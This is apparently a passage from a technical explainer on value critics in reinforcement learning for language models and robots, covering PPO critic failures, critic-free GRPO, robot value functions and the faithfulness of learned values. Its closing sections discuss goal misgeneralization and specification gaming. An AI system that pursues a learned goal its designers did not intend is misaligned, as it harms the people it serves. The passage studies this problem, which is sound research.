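If the best score is 100, ATAC's results give about 12 for the medium Hopper data and 1.7 for the HalfCheetah data in the table. Good performance is better evidence for the labels on the HalfCheetah data.

One reply is that the coverage is itself a human signal. People decide which robots to record, stop dangerous runs and throw away bad ones. Someone who deletes every recording of a robot scraping the wall has expressed a judgment about scraping, and a pessimistic learner follows it without any labels. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 safety datasets by deleting all the unsafe steps and then training ATAC and PSPI without further changes. The results roughly matched those of the best specialized safety methods, except on tasks that involved moving in a circle, where unsafe behavior measured two to six times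 the limit.

The reply holds when people selected the data for the quality of the behavior, but coverage conveys much less than labels do. It can't show that a person prefers one recorded route to another. A pessimistic learner also treats everything missing from the data as bad, whatever the reason. If nobody recorded route B because it was closed for repairs, the learner avoids that route just as it avoids scraping the wall. Li and colleagues warn that social biases in a dataset may persist for the same reason, since changing the rewards doesn't easily correct them. No new label on route A will make the robot try route B, so someone has to record the robot using route B.

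## Critics for language models judged only at the end

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of one) at a time. The state is the *prefix*, which is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. An answer can run to thousands of tokens, but in training it usually gets one score, at its last token. The score may come from a reward model trained on human comparisons. In mathematics it usually comes from an *answer checker*, a program that compares the final result with a known solution.

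Every earlier prefix is an unlabeled state that the critic has to value. The discount factor is normally 1, so a prefix's value is the average score of the answers the model would write from there. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the value is the probability of a right answer. Once two answers to the same prompt differ by a token, they never share a state again, so bootstrapping can't join them as it joined the two corridor recordings. Any comparison between them depends on how the network generalizes.

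The standard actor-critic algorithm here is *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. According to *Le Critique* (2026), developers using PPO with human feedback typically made the critic from a copy of the language model that outputs a single number. PPO calculates the advantage of the token written at step t as

A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

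where δ is the TD error. At λ = 1 the intermediate values cancel, which leaves the final score minus V(s_t).

Most of the experiments below use answer checkers. They show what happens to a single late score, whatever its source, but they don't include a reward model's errors.

### Starting from a reward model

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. An answer checker gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. With PPO's usual settings, the model's responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The reward depended only on the final result, so it did not favor short responses. Yuan and colleagues traced the problem to the critic.

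Researchers commonly start the critic from a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete answers, and it tends to give a half-written one a low score because it is incomplete. When it serves as a critic, its values therefore rise as the answer gets longer, even if the chance of success stays the same.

Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens and the model is right half the time, so the true value is 0 throughout, but the critic's values rise evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. Each step then has a TD error of about 0.001, except the last, where the average score of 0 is 0.5 below the critic's value. At λ = 0.95, early tokens get an average advantage of about 0.02 and the last token gets −0.5. The advantage is negative for roughly the last 64 tokens and positive for all the earlier ones. Training therefore reinforces early tokens and discourages late ones, which Yuan and colleagues blame for the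 shrinking answers.

The remedy is *value pretraining*, which freezes the policy, lets it write answers, and trains the critic on the observed scores before the policy starts to change. After this step, the answers no longer got shorter. After 100 steps of policy training, the score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The researchers suspect that the longest pretraining led to overfitting.

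### How far the score travels at λ = 0.95

The second problem was the critic's training target. At λ = 0.95, the final score's weight in the target for a token 100 steps earlier is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. For a token 1,000 steps earlier, it is about 5 × 10⁻²³. The rest of the target comes from the critic's own estimates for the prefixes in between.

This slows the score's spread back through the answer, but if the critic could store every value exactly, repeated updates would still lead to the same values at any λ, as they did in the corridor. At λ = 0.95, the average target reaches only 20 tokens ahead, so each pass over the same answers moves the score back by about 20 tokens, and a 2,000-token answer takes about 100 passes. PPO normally makes only a few passes before it collects new answers from a changed policy. The network's generalization can speed up the spread, but it can also cause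 leakage.

Yuan and colleagues therefore trained the critic with λ = 1 and kept a lower λ for the actor's advantages, because random variation in the scores harms the actor more. They report a rise on AIME from 5.6 to 49.0, but the first figure comes from a run with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and the second from one with 16,000. With the shorter limit throughout, the results were:

| Version | AIME score (%) |
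|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 |
| GRPO, a method without a critic | 35.8 |
| Pretrained critic, same λ for critic and actor | 29.4 |
| Pretrained critic with λ = 1, lower λ for the actor | 41.9 |

The third row doesn't show how much λ = 1 helped the critic. In another test, Yuan and colleagues fixed the critic's λ at 1 and varied the actor's. The scores were 34.3 at 0.9, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and 29.4 at 1. The last score matches the third row, so that row probably used λ = 1 for both networks. If so, the comparison shows that the actor benefits from a λ slightly below 1, but it doesn't test the critic's λ separately.

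*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) offers some independent support. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, PPO with λ = 0.95 did considerably worse than GRPO, but with λ = 1 it did nearly as well.

Both remedies are still in use. *T1* (2026), which trains a model to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, sets λ to 1 and trains the critic before it starts training the policy. It measures the critic by *explained variance*, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a critic that always predicts the average. In one set of runs, doubling the critic's learning rate relative to the policy's raised explained variance from −39 to 0.11, which means the better critic still explained only about a tenth of the variation in the scores.

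### Flat values without bootstrapping

Setting λ = 1 for the critic removes bootstrapping from its training, so the full final score becomes the target for every prefix. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that the critic can still be badly wrong. They trained the language model Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems, with an answer checker that gave 1 or 0. To estimate the true value of a prefix, they had the model complete it at least 128 times and took the share of completions that were correct. They did this for prefixes cut at 19 points in each of 64 answers. One such evaluation takes more than 150,000 completions, far too many to repeat at every training step.

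The sampled values often changed sharply within an answer, while the critic's values stayed nearly flat and sometimes moved in the opposite direction. This happened throughout training, in both right and wrong answers. Li and colleagues called this *value flattening* and proposed two causes.

The first is that every prefix of an answer has the same target, the final score R. If v_t is the critic's value at token t and v̄ is its average over the T tokens of the answer, the critic's loss is

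(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)²

The second term is the variance of the critic's values within the answer, so any rise or fall in those values adds to the loss.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the correct values have the lowest loss when averaged over enough answers. Suppose half of all answers take a good step midway, which raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, and the rest take a bad step, which lowers it to 0.2. The correct values then have an average squared error of 0.205, compared with 0.25 for a flat value of 0.5. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the general result. But within any single answer, a flat value equal to the average of the correct values always has a lower loss than the correct values themselves, and most long prefixes occur only once in the training data. The pressure towards flat values therefore probably matters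 because data are scarce.

The second proposed cause is that neighboring prefixes share almost all their tokens. An update at one prefix changes the value of the next by nearly the same amount, so a 2,000-token answer produces many near-copies of the same update. Li and colleagues confirmed that the critic's gradients become less similar as positions get farther apart.

Another test of the critic used FrozenLake, a simulated grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The game itself gives a score of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. As the grid grew and the training settings stayed fixed, the critic's values became smoother and less accurate. A larger grid probably also leaves less training for each square, so the test doesn't separate the effect of a larger task from the effect of too little data.

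### Training the critic at three points

Li and colleagues' remedy applies the critic's loss at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer. Answers of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth point at 95%. The actor still uses the critic's values at every token.

The critic's error in tracking changes within an answer fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three main points. These are the same points at which they trained it, so the figures could flatter the method. In the six examples they plotted, however, the critic's values were also more accurate over the answer as a whole. The policy improved too, as its average accuracy on seven mathematics tests shows:

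| Where the critic's loss applies | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Every token (ordinary PPO) | 37.6 |
| Three random points | 36.6 |
| 20%, 50% and 80% | 44.7 |
| 30%, 60% and 90% | 45.6 |

With a model of 8 billion parameters, the gain was smaller, from 48.5% to 50.5%.

Neither explanation easily accounts for the result for random points. Three random points contribute just as few terms to the loss, and in a long answer they usually lie hundreds of tokens apart, so their updates shouldn't be nearly identical. Li and colleagues see the failure of random placement as consistent with their account, but fixed positions seem to help for some other reason that their theory doesn't explain.

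### Adding up the evidence

Wang and colleagues measured how often a PPO critic's value moves in the same direction as the chance of success. They estimated that chance with an answer checker and an 8-billion-parameter model, sampling continuations from nine points in each answer. The critic was right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, about as often as a coin toss. In one answer, the model correctly derived sin²x = 0 but then wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.99, while the critic's value rose by 0.04.

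An ordinary critic values each prefix separately. TPPO (Tracking-Value PPO) instead builds each value from the changes that led to it, using Bayes' rule. If the log-odds of a value V are log(V / (1 − V)), then each new token changes them by

log [ P(token | success) / P(token | failure) ]

where both probabilities also depend on the prefix. For example, a token that is twice as common in successful continuations as in failed ones doubles the odds, which raises a value of 0.5 to 0.67. TPPO's critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum into a probability. Each number affects all later values, so training adjusts it using the errors at all later positions. The final score is still the only label.

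TPPO raised average accuracy on seven mathematics tests from 34.6% to 41.6% with the 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 45.9% with the larger one. But when Wang and colleagues trained different critics for the same fixed policy, TPPO's critic got the direction of change right only 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss function.

TPPO's advantages also reportedly had the right sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's. This is weak evidence of better tracking, because at λ = 1 the advantage is the score minus the value. If the score is 0 or 1, any value strictly between 0 and 1 gives the advantage the right sign, however inaccurate the value is. TPPO's values always lie in that range, whereas an ordinary critic can output a value above 1 or below 0.

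TPPO assumes a score of 0 or 1, so it would need changes before it could use the graded scores of a reward model.

### Critics that write out their reasoning

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that an ordinary critic doesn't do enough computation. Judging whether a half-finished proof will succeed may require working out some of the remaining steps, but the critic has to produce its estimate in a single pass through the network. They support this with results from complexity theory showing that some value functions are probably too hard for any fixed-depth network. Those results concern specially constructed tasks, so they make the limit plausible for mathematics problems but don't prove it.

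One set of experiments used a score for correctness alone. Ordinary critics with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters were trained to estimate the value of one fixed policy's answers, ten times at each size. Larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results varied sharply between repeats.

Shan and colleagues' *generative critic* is a language model that reasons in writing and then rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the size and recent success rate of the model that wrote the answer. These matter because a value depends on which model will finish the answer. A half-written proof may have a value of 0.9 if a strong model will finish it and 0.2 if a weak one will. GPT-5, used as a critic without special training, had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained generative critic.

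Larger generative critics were more accurate. The generative critic's error was 20% lower than an ordinary critic's on new problems of the same kind, and 52% lower on AIME problems. Given eight possible next steps, the generative critic picked the best one 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary critic and 12.5% for random guessing.

The policy gained much less, with average accuracy on six mathematics tests of 51.9% using the generative critic, 50.4% using a pretrained ordinary critic and 50.2% using GRPO. Each round of training with the generative critic also takes about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO.

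### Value models trained directly on preferences

Usually a reward model learns from preference data, and the critic then learns from the reward model. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, skipped the reward model. They took UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers with quality scores, and used TD learning to train a value model to predict an answer's score from each of its prefixes. A variant gave the preferred answer in each pair 1 and the rejected one −1, with similar results. They then froze the value model and used it as the critic, so policy training needed no further scores.

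Huang and colleagues argue that preference data contain a fixed amount of information, so if no new judgments arrive during training, passing that information through a reward model first adds nothing. They prove that training a value model directly leads to nearly the same policy updates as going through a reward model, provided both methods give accurate values. However, whether a frozen value model stays accurate is the main thing in doubt. A reward model can score the new answers that a changed policy writes, while a frozen value model can only generalize from the answers in the dataset. Huang and colleagues partly address this by also giving the value model examples of the policy's other answers. They accept that its guidance may fail if conditions change a lot during training.

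The frozen value model performed as well as or better than PPO in tests. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to difficult prompts, a policy based on Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 39.2 with the frozen value model and 36.3 with PPO. With the base version of Llama 3 8B, the scores were almost equal, at 11.8 and 11.7. The frozen model identified the better of two UltraFeedback answers 68.1% of the time, compared with 60.6% for PPO's critic. Training the base version with the frozen model also used 23% less memory and took 32% less time per step than PPO.

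### Doing without a critic

Many developers have dropped the critic entirely. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the best-known alternative, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares their scores:

A = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If two of eight answers are right, each token in a right answer gets 1.73 and each token in a wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight answers have the same score, the advantages are 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

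GRPO drops the critic mainly to save memory and computation, since a critic is usually about as large as the policy. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that PPO needs careful tuning of λ, and Liu and colleagues also cite the poor accuracy of critics when answers are long and scores are rare. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often needs far more answers per prompt. Having people score them all would be impractical, but a reward model or an answer checker can do it easily.

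Without a critic, training doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within an answer. In the answer that went wrong at x = 0, GRPO would penalize the correct derivation as much as the false claim that followed it. This partly evens out over many answers, because correct steps appear more often in successful ones, but learning takes more data.

If a critic's value V hardly changes within an answer, then at λ = 1 the advantage hardly changes either. PPO then gives every token in the answer nearly the same advantage, much as GRPO does, but uses more compute because it also trains a critic. These nearly uniform advantages may be why ordinary PPO and GRPO perform so similarly. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter experiments by Li and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, the two methods' average scores on mathematics tests differ by less than 2 percentage points.

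Recent work has tried to make critics more accurate or reduce the computing resources they need. Liu and colleagues found that two 1.7-billion-parameter critics could guide a 14-billion-parameter policy, and their design cut peak memory by 20%. *EasyPPO* (2026) gives less weight to prompts with highly variable scores, which it identifies as a source of instability because they dominate the critic's updates. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026), the critic receives other answers to the same prompt along with their scores, so it can infer both what earns a high score and how the policy tends to behave.

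### What the critic leaves behind

After training, developers normally keep the policy and discard the critic. The critic's errors therefore matter through their effect on the policy, and that effect depends on how training used the critic's values.

With λ = 1 for the actor, the advantage is the final score minus V(s_t). The critic computes V(s_t) before the model chooses the next token, so V(s_t) is the same for every token the model could choose. Averaged over enough answers, subtracting it doesn't change the direction of the basic policy update, however inaccurate the critic is. Li and colleagues point out that the critic's errors don't fully cancel in practice because each batch is small. These errors can also change which updates PPO limits.

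With λ = 0.95 for the actor, the critic's errors can also change the direction of training. A token 100 steps from the end gets almost all its advantage from the critic's estimates for the next few dozen prefixes, and those prefixes depend on which token the model chose. The formula used by Yuan and colleagues still contains the critic's values for later prefixes, so it is unbiased only if those values are right, although they argue that using a separately trained critic adds no bias here.

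Huang and colleagues' frozen value model has even more influence, because no later score corrects it. If it overrates a certain kind of opening, the policy learns to write that opening, regardless of how people would have judged the finished answer. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) takes a middle approach. Its method continues an answer for a short stretch and updates the policy using the critic's value at that point, but also fits the critic to the final scores of complete answers.

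Some of these effects are easy to see in the finished policy. Training with Yuan and colleagues' first critic produced a model that wrote short, mostly wrong answers. When Li and colleagues omitted the extra training point near the end of long answers, the policy's accuracy fell only from 45.6% to 44.1%, but its repetition rate rose from 1.1% to 18.3%.

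## Robot value functions trained from success marks and corrections

A robot folding a shirt works for minutes and gets one judgment at the end, so its labels are about as sparse as those of a language model writing a proof. A person can also take the controls when the robot goes wrong, so robot critics often learn from both a human success mark for each episode and occasional takeovers.

Many of these robots run *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into a short sequence of movements called an *action chunk*. Developers first train a VLA to imitate people operating robots by remote control, then improve it using its own attempts.

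### Counting down to success

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a VLA built by the company Physical Intelligence and its training method, RECAP. A person marks each episode as a success or a failure, and the program converts the mark into rewards:

- −1 for every step before the last
- 0 for the last step of a successful episode
- −C for the last step of a failed episode, where C is a large constant

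RECAP doesn't discount future rewards, so the return from any step of a successful episode is minus the number of steps left. It divides these returns by the task's maximum episode length to put the values between −1 and 0.

The value function is a network with 670 million parameters. It uses Monte Carlo learning with a classification loss, predicting which of 201 bins the observed return falls into.

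To judge an action, the program compares the predicted time left before and after it. With V measured in steps, the advantage over the next N steps is

A = −N + V(N steps later) − V(now)

Suppose the robot sends 50 commands a second and the network predicts 3,000 more steps. If it predicts 2,950 one second later, the advantage is −50 − 2,950 + 3,000 = 0, because the robot progressed as expected. If the robot instead drops a sleeve and the prediction rises to 3,100, the advantage is −150. Physical Intelligence gives the example of an espresso machine's portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee. A robot that picks it up at the wrong angle later struggles to insert it. A good value function falls at the grasp, where the mistake happened.

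The policy then learns to imitate all the recordings, good and bad. Its input also includes the text "Advantage: positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Human corrections always get the positive text, whatever the value function predicts, on the assumption that experts correct well. When the trained robot runs, the program always supplies the positive text to get good behavior.

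Amin and colleagues call their estimator less optimal than an off-policy Q-function but "simple and highly reliable". In the conference version, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) again note that a Q-function trained by TD learning might do better. They leave off-policy estimators to future work.

### What RECAP achieved

Training begins with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For each task, the robot then goes through one or more rounds of collecting attempts and retraining. The table compares the final model with the same model before it learned from its own attempts. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour.

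| Task | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | Success above 90%, throughput up 50% over two rounds |
| Varied laundry, scored on button-up shirts | 500 s | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved, success below 90% |
| Double espresso | 200 s | Success above 90%, throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Box assembly | 600 s | Success about 90% for folding and labeling, throughput doubled over two rounds |

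Each T-shirt round used 300 attempts and no corrections, so the success marks alone were enough for that task. Each box round used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with takeovers, and throughput fell after the first round, then rose.

The improvement also depended on how training used the value function. When Amin and colleagues trained a policy on the same T-shirt recordings with *advantage-weighted regression* (AWR), which copies actions in proportion to their estimated advantage, throughput was far lower. Both methods took their advantages from the value function.

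### A careful fold and a careless one

RECAP's target gives higher values to faster successes, which is right only if the person cared about time. Suppose that in half the recordings, the robot smooths the collar before folding the shirt and takes 120 seconds, or 6,000 steps. In the other half, it skips the collar and takes 60 seconds, or 3,000 steps. The person marks all of them as successes but would rather wear a shirt with a smoothed collar.

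Both recordings start with the same flat shirt, so its value is the average, −4,500. One second later, the network can see which fold is under way:

- Careful fold: −50 − 5,950 + 4,500 = −1,500
- Careless fold: −50 − 2,950 + 4,500 = +1,500

If the threshold is between these numbers, the program labels the smoothing "negative" and the shortcut "positive". The policy learns to skip smoothing the collar, although nobody said that the shirt finished faster was better.

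Failure marks can correct this, but how many are needed depends on the constant C, which the programmer sets and the person marking the shirts never sees. C determines how many seconds of work a rejected shirt equals. If a rejected fold has a value of −10,000, the person must reject more than 43% of the careless folds before the careful ones have the higher value. If it has a value of −33,000, rejecting 10% is enough.

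Amin and colleagues combined raters' scores for several aspects of quality into the success label, so a careless fold could count as a failure. In one test, a shirt counted as a success only if its collar was centered and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. A strict label can therefore teach a robot to work carefully. The problem remains only for differences that the label leaves out, where training favors the faster attempt, though speed may well be what people want in a factory.

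Takeovers raise a related problem. If an operator takes over to fix a bad fold and the episode ends in success, the value function's target for each step before the takeover is the time remaining until that success. The mistake is therefore penalized only for the seconds it wasted.

### Labels for progress

Other methods replace the countdown with a measure of progress. Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, train a network on successful recordings to predict t/T, the share of the episode that has passed. This removes the difference in value between the two folds at the start:

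| Time | Careful, countdown | Careless, countdown | Careful, progress | Careless, progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | −0.60 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 s | −0.45 | −0.15 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 60 s | −0.30 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 120 s | 0 | – | 1 | – |

RePO-VLA uses the progress network only to score failed episodes. Before training the policy, it labels the steps as follows:

- Every step of a success, and every step of a recovery from an error, gets 1.
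- Every step that leads into an error the robot later recovers from gets 0.
- A step in a failed episode gets the episode's progress score times (1 − t/T)³.

If a failed fold has a progress score of 0.8, its label is 0.34 a quarter of the way through and 0.1 at the halfway point. The early movements keep some value because they may have been fine. As in RECAP, the policy receives the label as an input, and developers set it to 1 when the robot is in use. A fast successful fold and a slow one both get 1 throughout, so the labels don't reflect speed.

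The zero labels mark the steps just before a correction as bad, which PVP's bootstrapped values mostly don't do. Placing these labels requires knowing where the error ends and the recovery begins. Liufu and colleagues often knew this because they had caused the errors, by injecting faults in simulation or setting up bad situations on real robots. Under deliberate disruption, the average success rate rose from 20% to 75%. Some of that gain may come from the additional recordings of recoveries rather than from the labels.

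*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a value function on successful and failed recordings with three losses: the bootstrapped TD error, the error against a progress target that rises steadily over an episode, and a small conservative Q-learning penalty on actions outside the data. A second network with two output heads learns to predict these values, and the program uses the lower of the two predictions to limit overestimation.

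The values decide when the robot needs help. The program adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate ε:

risk = (1 − V) × Σ γᵢ (ε − recent change in V)

where the weights γᵢ are smaller for older steps. When the risk is high, a recovery policy steers the robot towards a high-value state that followed a similar problem in the past. On five real tasks, the robot succeeded in 88% of trials, compared with 81% for HiL-SERL, the human-in-the-loop method it builds on. That is seven more successes in 100 trials. The drop in human control, from 34.3% to 14.6% of training steps, is the clearer result.

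A careful worker could trigger this alarm. If ε is set to match the careless fold's progress of 1/60 of the task per second, the careful fold progresses half as fast and falls below ε at every step. The program might then classify the smoothing as a stall and interrupt it.

### Operators who don't agree with themselves

The timing of a takeover also carries information. RLIF, described earlier, gives −1 to the step before a takeover, which assumes that people step in at consistent moments. To test this assumption, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, showed two operators 100 videos of failed robot attempts, five times each, and asked when they would intervene. More than half of the intervention times differed between viewings by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

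GAINS keeps the reward of −1 and adds a reward of +10 for success. The same action in the same situation may or may not lead to a takeover, so its return varies. The critics therefore predict the distribution of returns as a set of quantiles, which they learn by bootstrapping from the predicted distribution at the next step. They discard the highest predictions from each target to limit overestimation.

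During training, the robot samples several actions and takes the one whose lower quantiles have the highest average. Suppose action A succeeds 70% of the time, which is worth 10, and the other 30% of the time an operator steps in and the attempt ends at −1. Action B always returns 6. A averages 6.7, so an ordinary critic rates it higher. The worst half of A's outcomes averages only 3.4, so a critic that uses only the lower half rates B higher.

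This makes the robot cautious, but the distribution doesn't show why the returns vary. If a nervous operator caused the 30%, the robot avoids a harmless action. Judging by lower quantiles effectively gives the strictest operator the most influence.

In simulation, people chose when to intervene and a trained program supplied the corrections. On the box-arranging task, GAINS reached a success rate of 94%, which Zhang and colleagues report as 44% above RLIF. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, it passed 90% within 35 to 60 minutes of training. Predicting a single value instead of a distribution clearly lowered success on the box task, but the largest reported drop, 30.7%, came from restoring a standard loss function that limits the effect of large errors. This weakened the success reward of +10 as it spread backwards. Part of GAINS's advantage therefore has little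 to do with inconsistent operators.

People are also inconsistent in what they do after taking over. When someone guides a plug into a socket, the sideways alignment may be the same every time while the speed of the push varies. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict both the correction and its variance for each dimension of the movement. The policy has to stay close to the human where corrections are consistent and can follow a bootstrapped critic where they vary. BEE averaged 91.2% over four tasks, compared with 57.5% for RLT, which treats all dimensions alike. RLT reached 96.7% on phone charging, but with about three times as much data.

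*RL Token* (2026), also by Physical Intelligence, describes RLT, which leaves the large VLA unchanged and trains a small actor and critic on a summary of the VLA's internal signals. According to Physical Intelligence, these networks are small enough to update in real time. The company trains this small critic by bootstrapping, although it chose Monte Carlo learning for its large value function.

### Bootstrapping against Monte Carlo

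In *ALOE*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that Monte Carlo values describe the wrong policy, because a robot's recordings mix old policies, demonstrations and corrections. Suppose 80 old attempts from a certain grasp succeeded 20% of the time, and 20 attempts by the current policy, which has learned to recover from slips, succeeded 90% of the time. The average return is 0.34, but the current policy's chance of success is 0.9. ALOE's target instead uses the critic's value for an action chunk that the current policy would choose next. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this combines all three parts of the deadly triad, and they use the lowest estimate from several critics to guard against overestimation.

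ALOE had the highest success rate on all four real-world tasks, with 60 trials per task. AWR, the Monte Carlo baseline, updated the policy in the same way. But ALOE's critics estimate the value of actions in each state, while AWR's estimates only the value of states, so the difference in success can't be attributed to bootstrapping alone.

*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) tested critics in simulation, where they can be compared more closely. Each critic picked the best of 32 action chunks proposed by an unchanged VLA. Critics trained on TD targets with an ordinary squared error gave the largest and most consistent gains, ahead of those trained on Monte Carlo targets. Critics that predict distributions did poorly when they had to cover many tasks, perhaps because returns differ so much between tasks. This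 raises doubts about RECAP's value function, which predicts a distribution over bins, but the result may not apply to RECAP's far larger network.

*QPILOTS* (2026) reports a similar result on a single simulated task. A critic that bootstrapped from the next recorded action reached 90% success, while Monte Carlo learning started more slowly because large negative returns dominated its early data. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, a Monte Carlo model gave fairly high scores to a robot that had failed to grasp the object, while the temporal-difference model's scores stayed low.

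Korniak and colleagues' critics also helped with objects absent from their training. Success at picking up wine bottles rose from 24% to 44% once the training tasks included similar shapes such as soap dispensers. The VLA hadn't changed, so the gain came from the critic's generalization. Training the policy to maximize a critic's values instead gave only 12% success with wine bottles, well below the original policy's rate, even though this method did best overall.

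*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest real-world test of a bootstrapped critic covered here. The team trained one policy for eight tasks on 16 two-armed robots, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The policy averaged 95% success. It improved most on tasks that take three to five minutes, such as making tea, where the critic must pass a single late reward back through the most steps. The result isn't directly comparable with RECAP's 90%, because the tasks, robots and time limits were different.

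Some bootstrapped critics help very little. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming over Action Chunks for Steering VLA Policies* (Park, 2026) reports that a TD critic raised a VLA's success rate on 18 simulated kitchen tasks only from 49.7% to 50.8%. A critic with the same architecture and data raised it to 59.2% when Park trained it by solving a constrained optimization problem based on the Bellman equation. That method also relates each value to later values, so the result doesn't favor Monte Carlo learning, but it suggests that the usual TD updates can waste much of the information in the recordings.

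*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) compares RECAP, which uses Monte Carlo learning, with RLT, which uses bootstrapping, on five real tasks. Both started from the same policies, which succeeded 81.0% of the time on average. RECAP raised this to about 85.8% and RLT to about 85.0%. The comparison of the two kinds of learning is rough, because RLT learned on one robot while RECAP used recordings from many, and RECAP had only one round of training. On packing a phone, RECAP's success rate fell from 79.2% to 75.0%.

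A third method in the same study reached 97.3% without any value function. It takes up to three seconds of video from shortly before a failure, finds similar moments in successful episodes, and trains the policy more often on what the robot did there. People gave it only success marks and scene resets, while RECAP and RLT also received corrections. The method learned from up to 96 robots, and its advantage depended on having enough of them. With eight, it made the policy worse on two of the tasks.

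## When the values stop reflecting what people meant

A robot can perform well even if its critic doesn't rate situations as people would. To check the critic itself, we need something to compare its values with.

A value is *faithful* if it equals the value we would compute from the judgments that the same people would give, on reflection, for every state that follows. If m is the reward that correctly expresses such a judgment at each step, the faithful value of a state is

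V_m(s) = E[m₁ + γm₂ + γ²m₃ + …]

Nobody can collect all these judgments, and people may disagree or change their minds, so this is an ideal that a program cannot calculate.

### Four sources of error

Take the cup-shelving robot again, working for a person who wants only clean cups on the shelf. Its critic's values can stop being faithful in four ways:

| Source of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Misread label | The person marks each shelving as the right move. The program adds up the marks, so the robot takes cups down and shelves them again. |
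| Wrongly generalized label | People have judged clean and soapy cups of every color, but the network mistakes a clean cup for a soapy one under a dim lamp. |
| Propagation error | The reward at the shelf is right, but leakage makes the value at the sink too high. |
| Concept the labels never pinned down | Every clean cup in the recordings was white, and every soapy one was blue. |

Treating a hasty judgment as a considered one is also a misreading, for example when a person approves a cup at a glance but would have rejected it after a closer look.

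The critic can misjudge a new cup because it generalized a label wrongly or because the labels never made clear which concept the person meant. A better network could fix the first problem if the existing labels contain enough information to show that lighting doesn't matter, but no network could learn from the white and blue cups alone whether the person cared about soap or color.

A value function can therefore converge perfectly and still lack the concept people had in mind. A critic that responds only to color gives the right value to every recorded step, so its TD error is 0 and more replay doesn't change its values. But ten steps before the robot shelves a clean blue cup, the critic gives a value of 0, while the faithful value at γ = 0.99 is 0.90.

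### Two sets of preferences that fit the same choices

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give an example that needs no neural network. A program learns to book flights for Alice from her past choices. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the weights 1, −5 and 2 also explain her choices. Here is one of them:

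| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, non-stop, night (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

Alice's choice ranks first under both her own weights and the ones the program fitted, so she made no mistake and the program matched her choices perfectly. Now suppose she can choose between two non-stop flights, one by day at a cost of 4 and one by night at a cost of 9. Her own weights give them scores of −4 and −12, so she would take the day flight. The program's weights give them scores of 4 and 11, so it books the more expensive night flight.

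Shah and colleagues study *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. They distinguish it from *specification gaming*, in which the feedback itself rewards the wrong behavior.

### The coin and the wall

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known test of whether a critic has learned the intended goal. The test uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The game gives a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. This programmed reward stands in for a human label, so there is no doubt that the label is correct.

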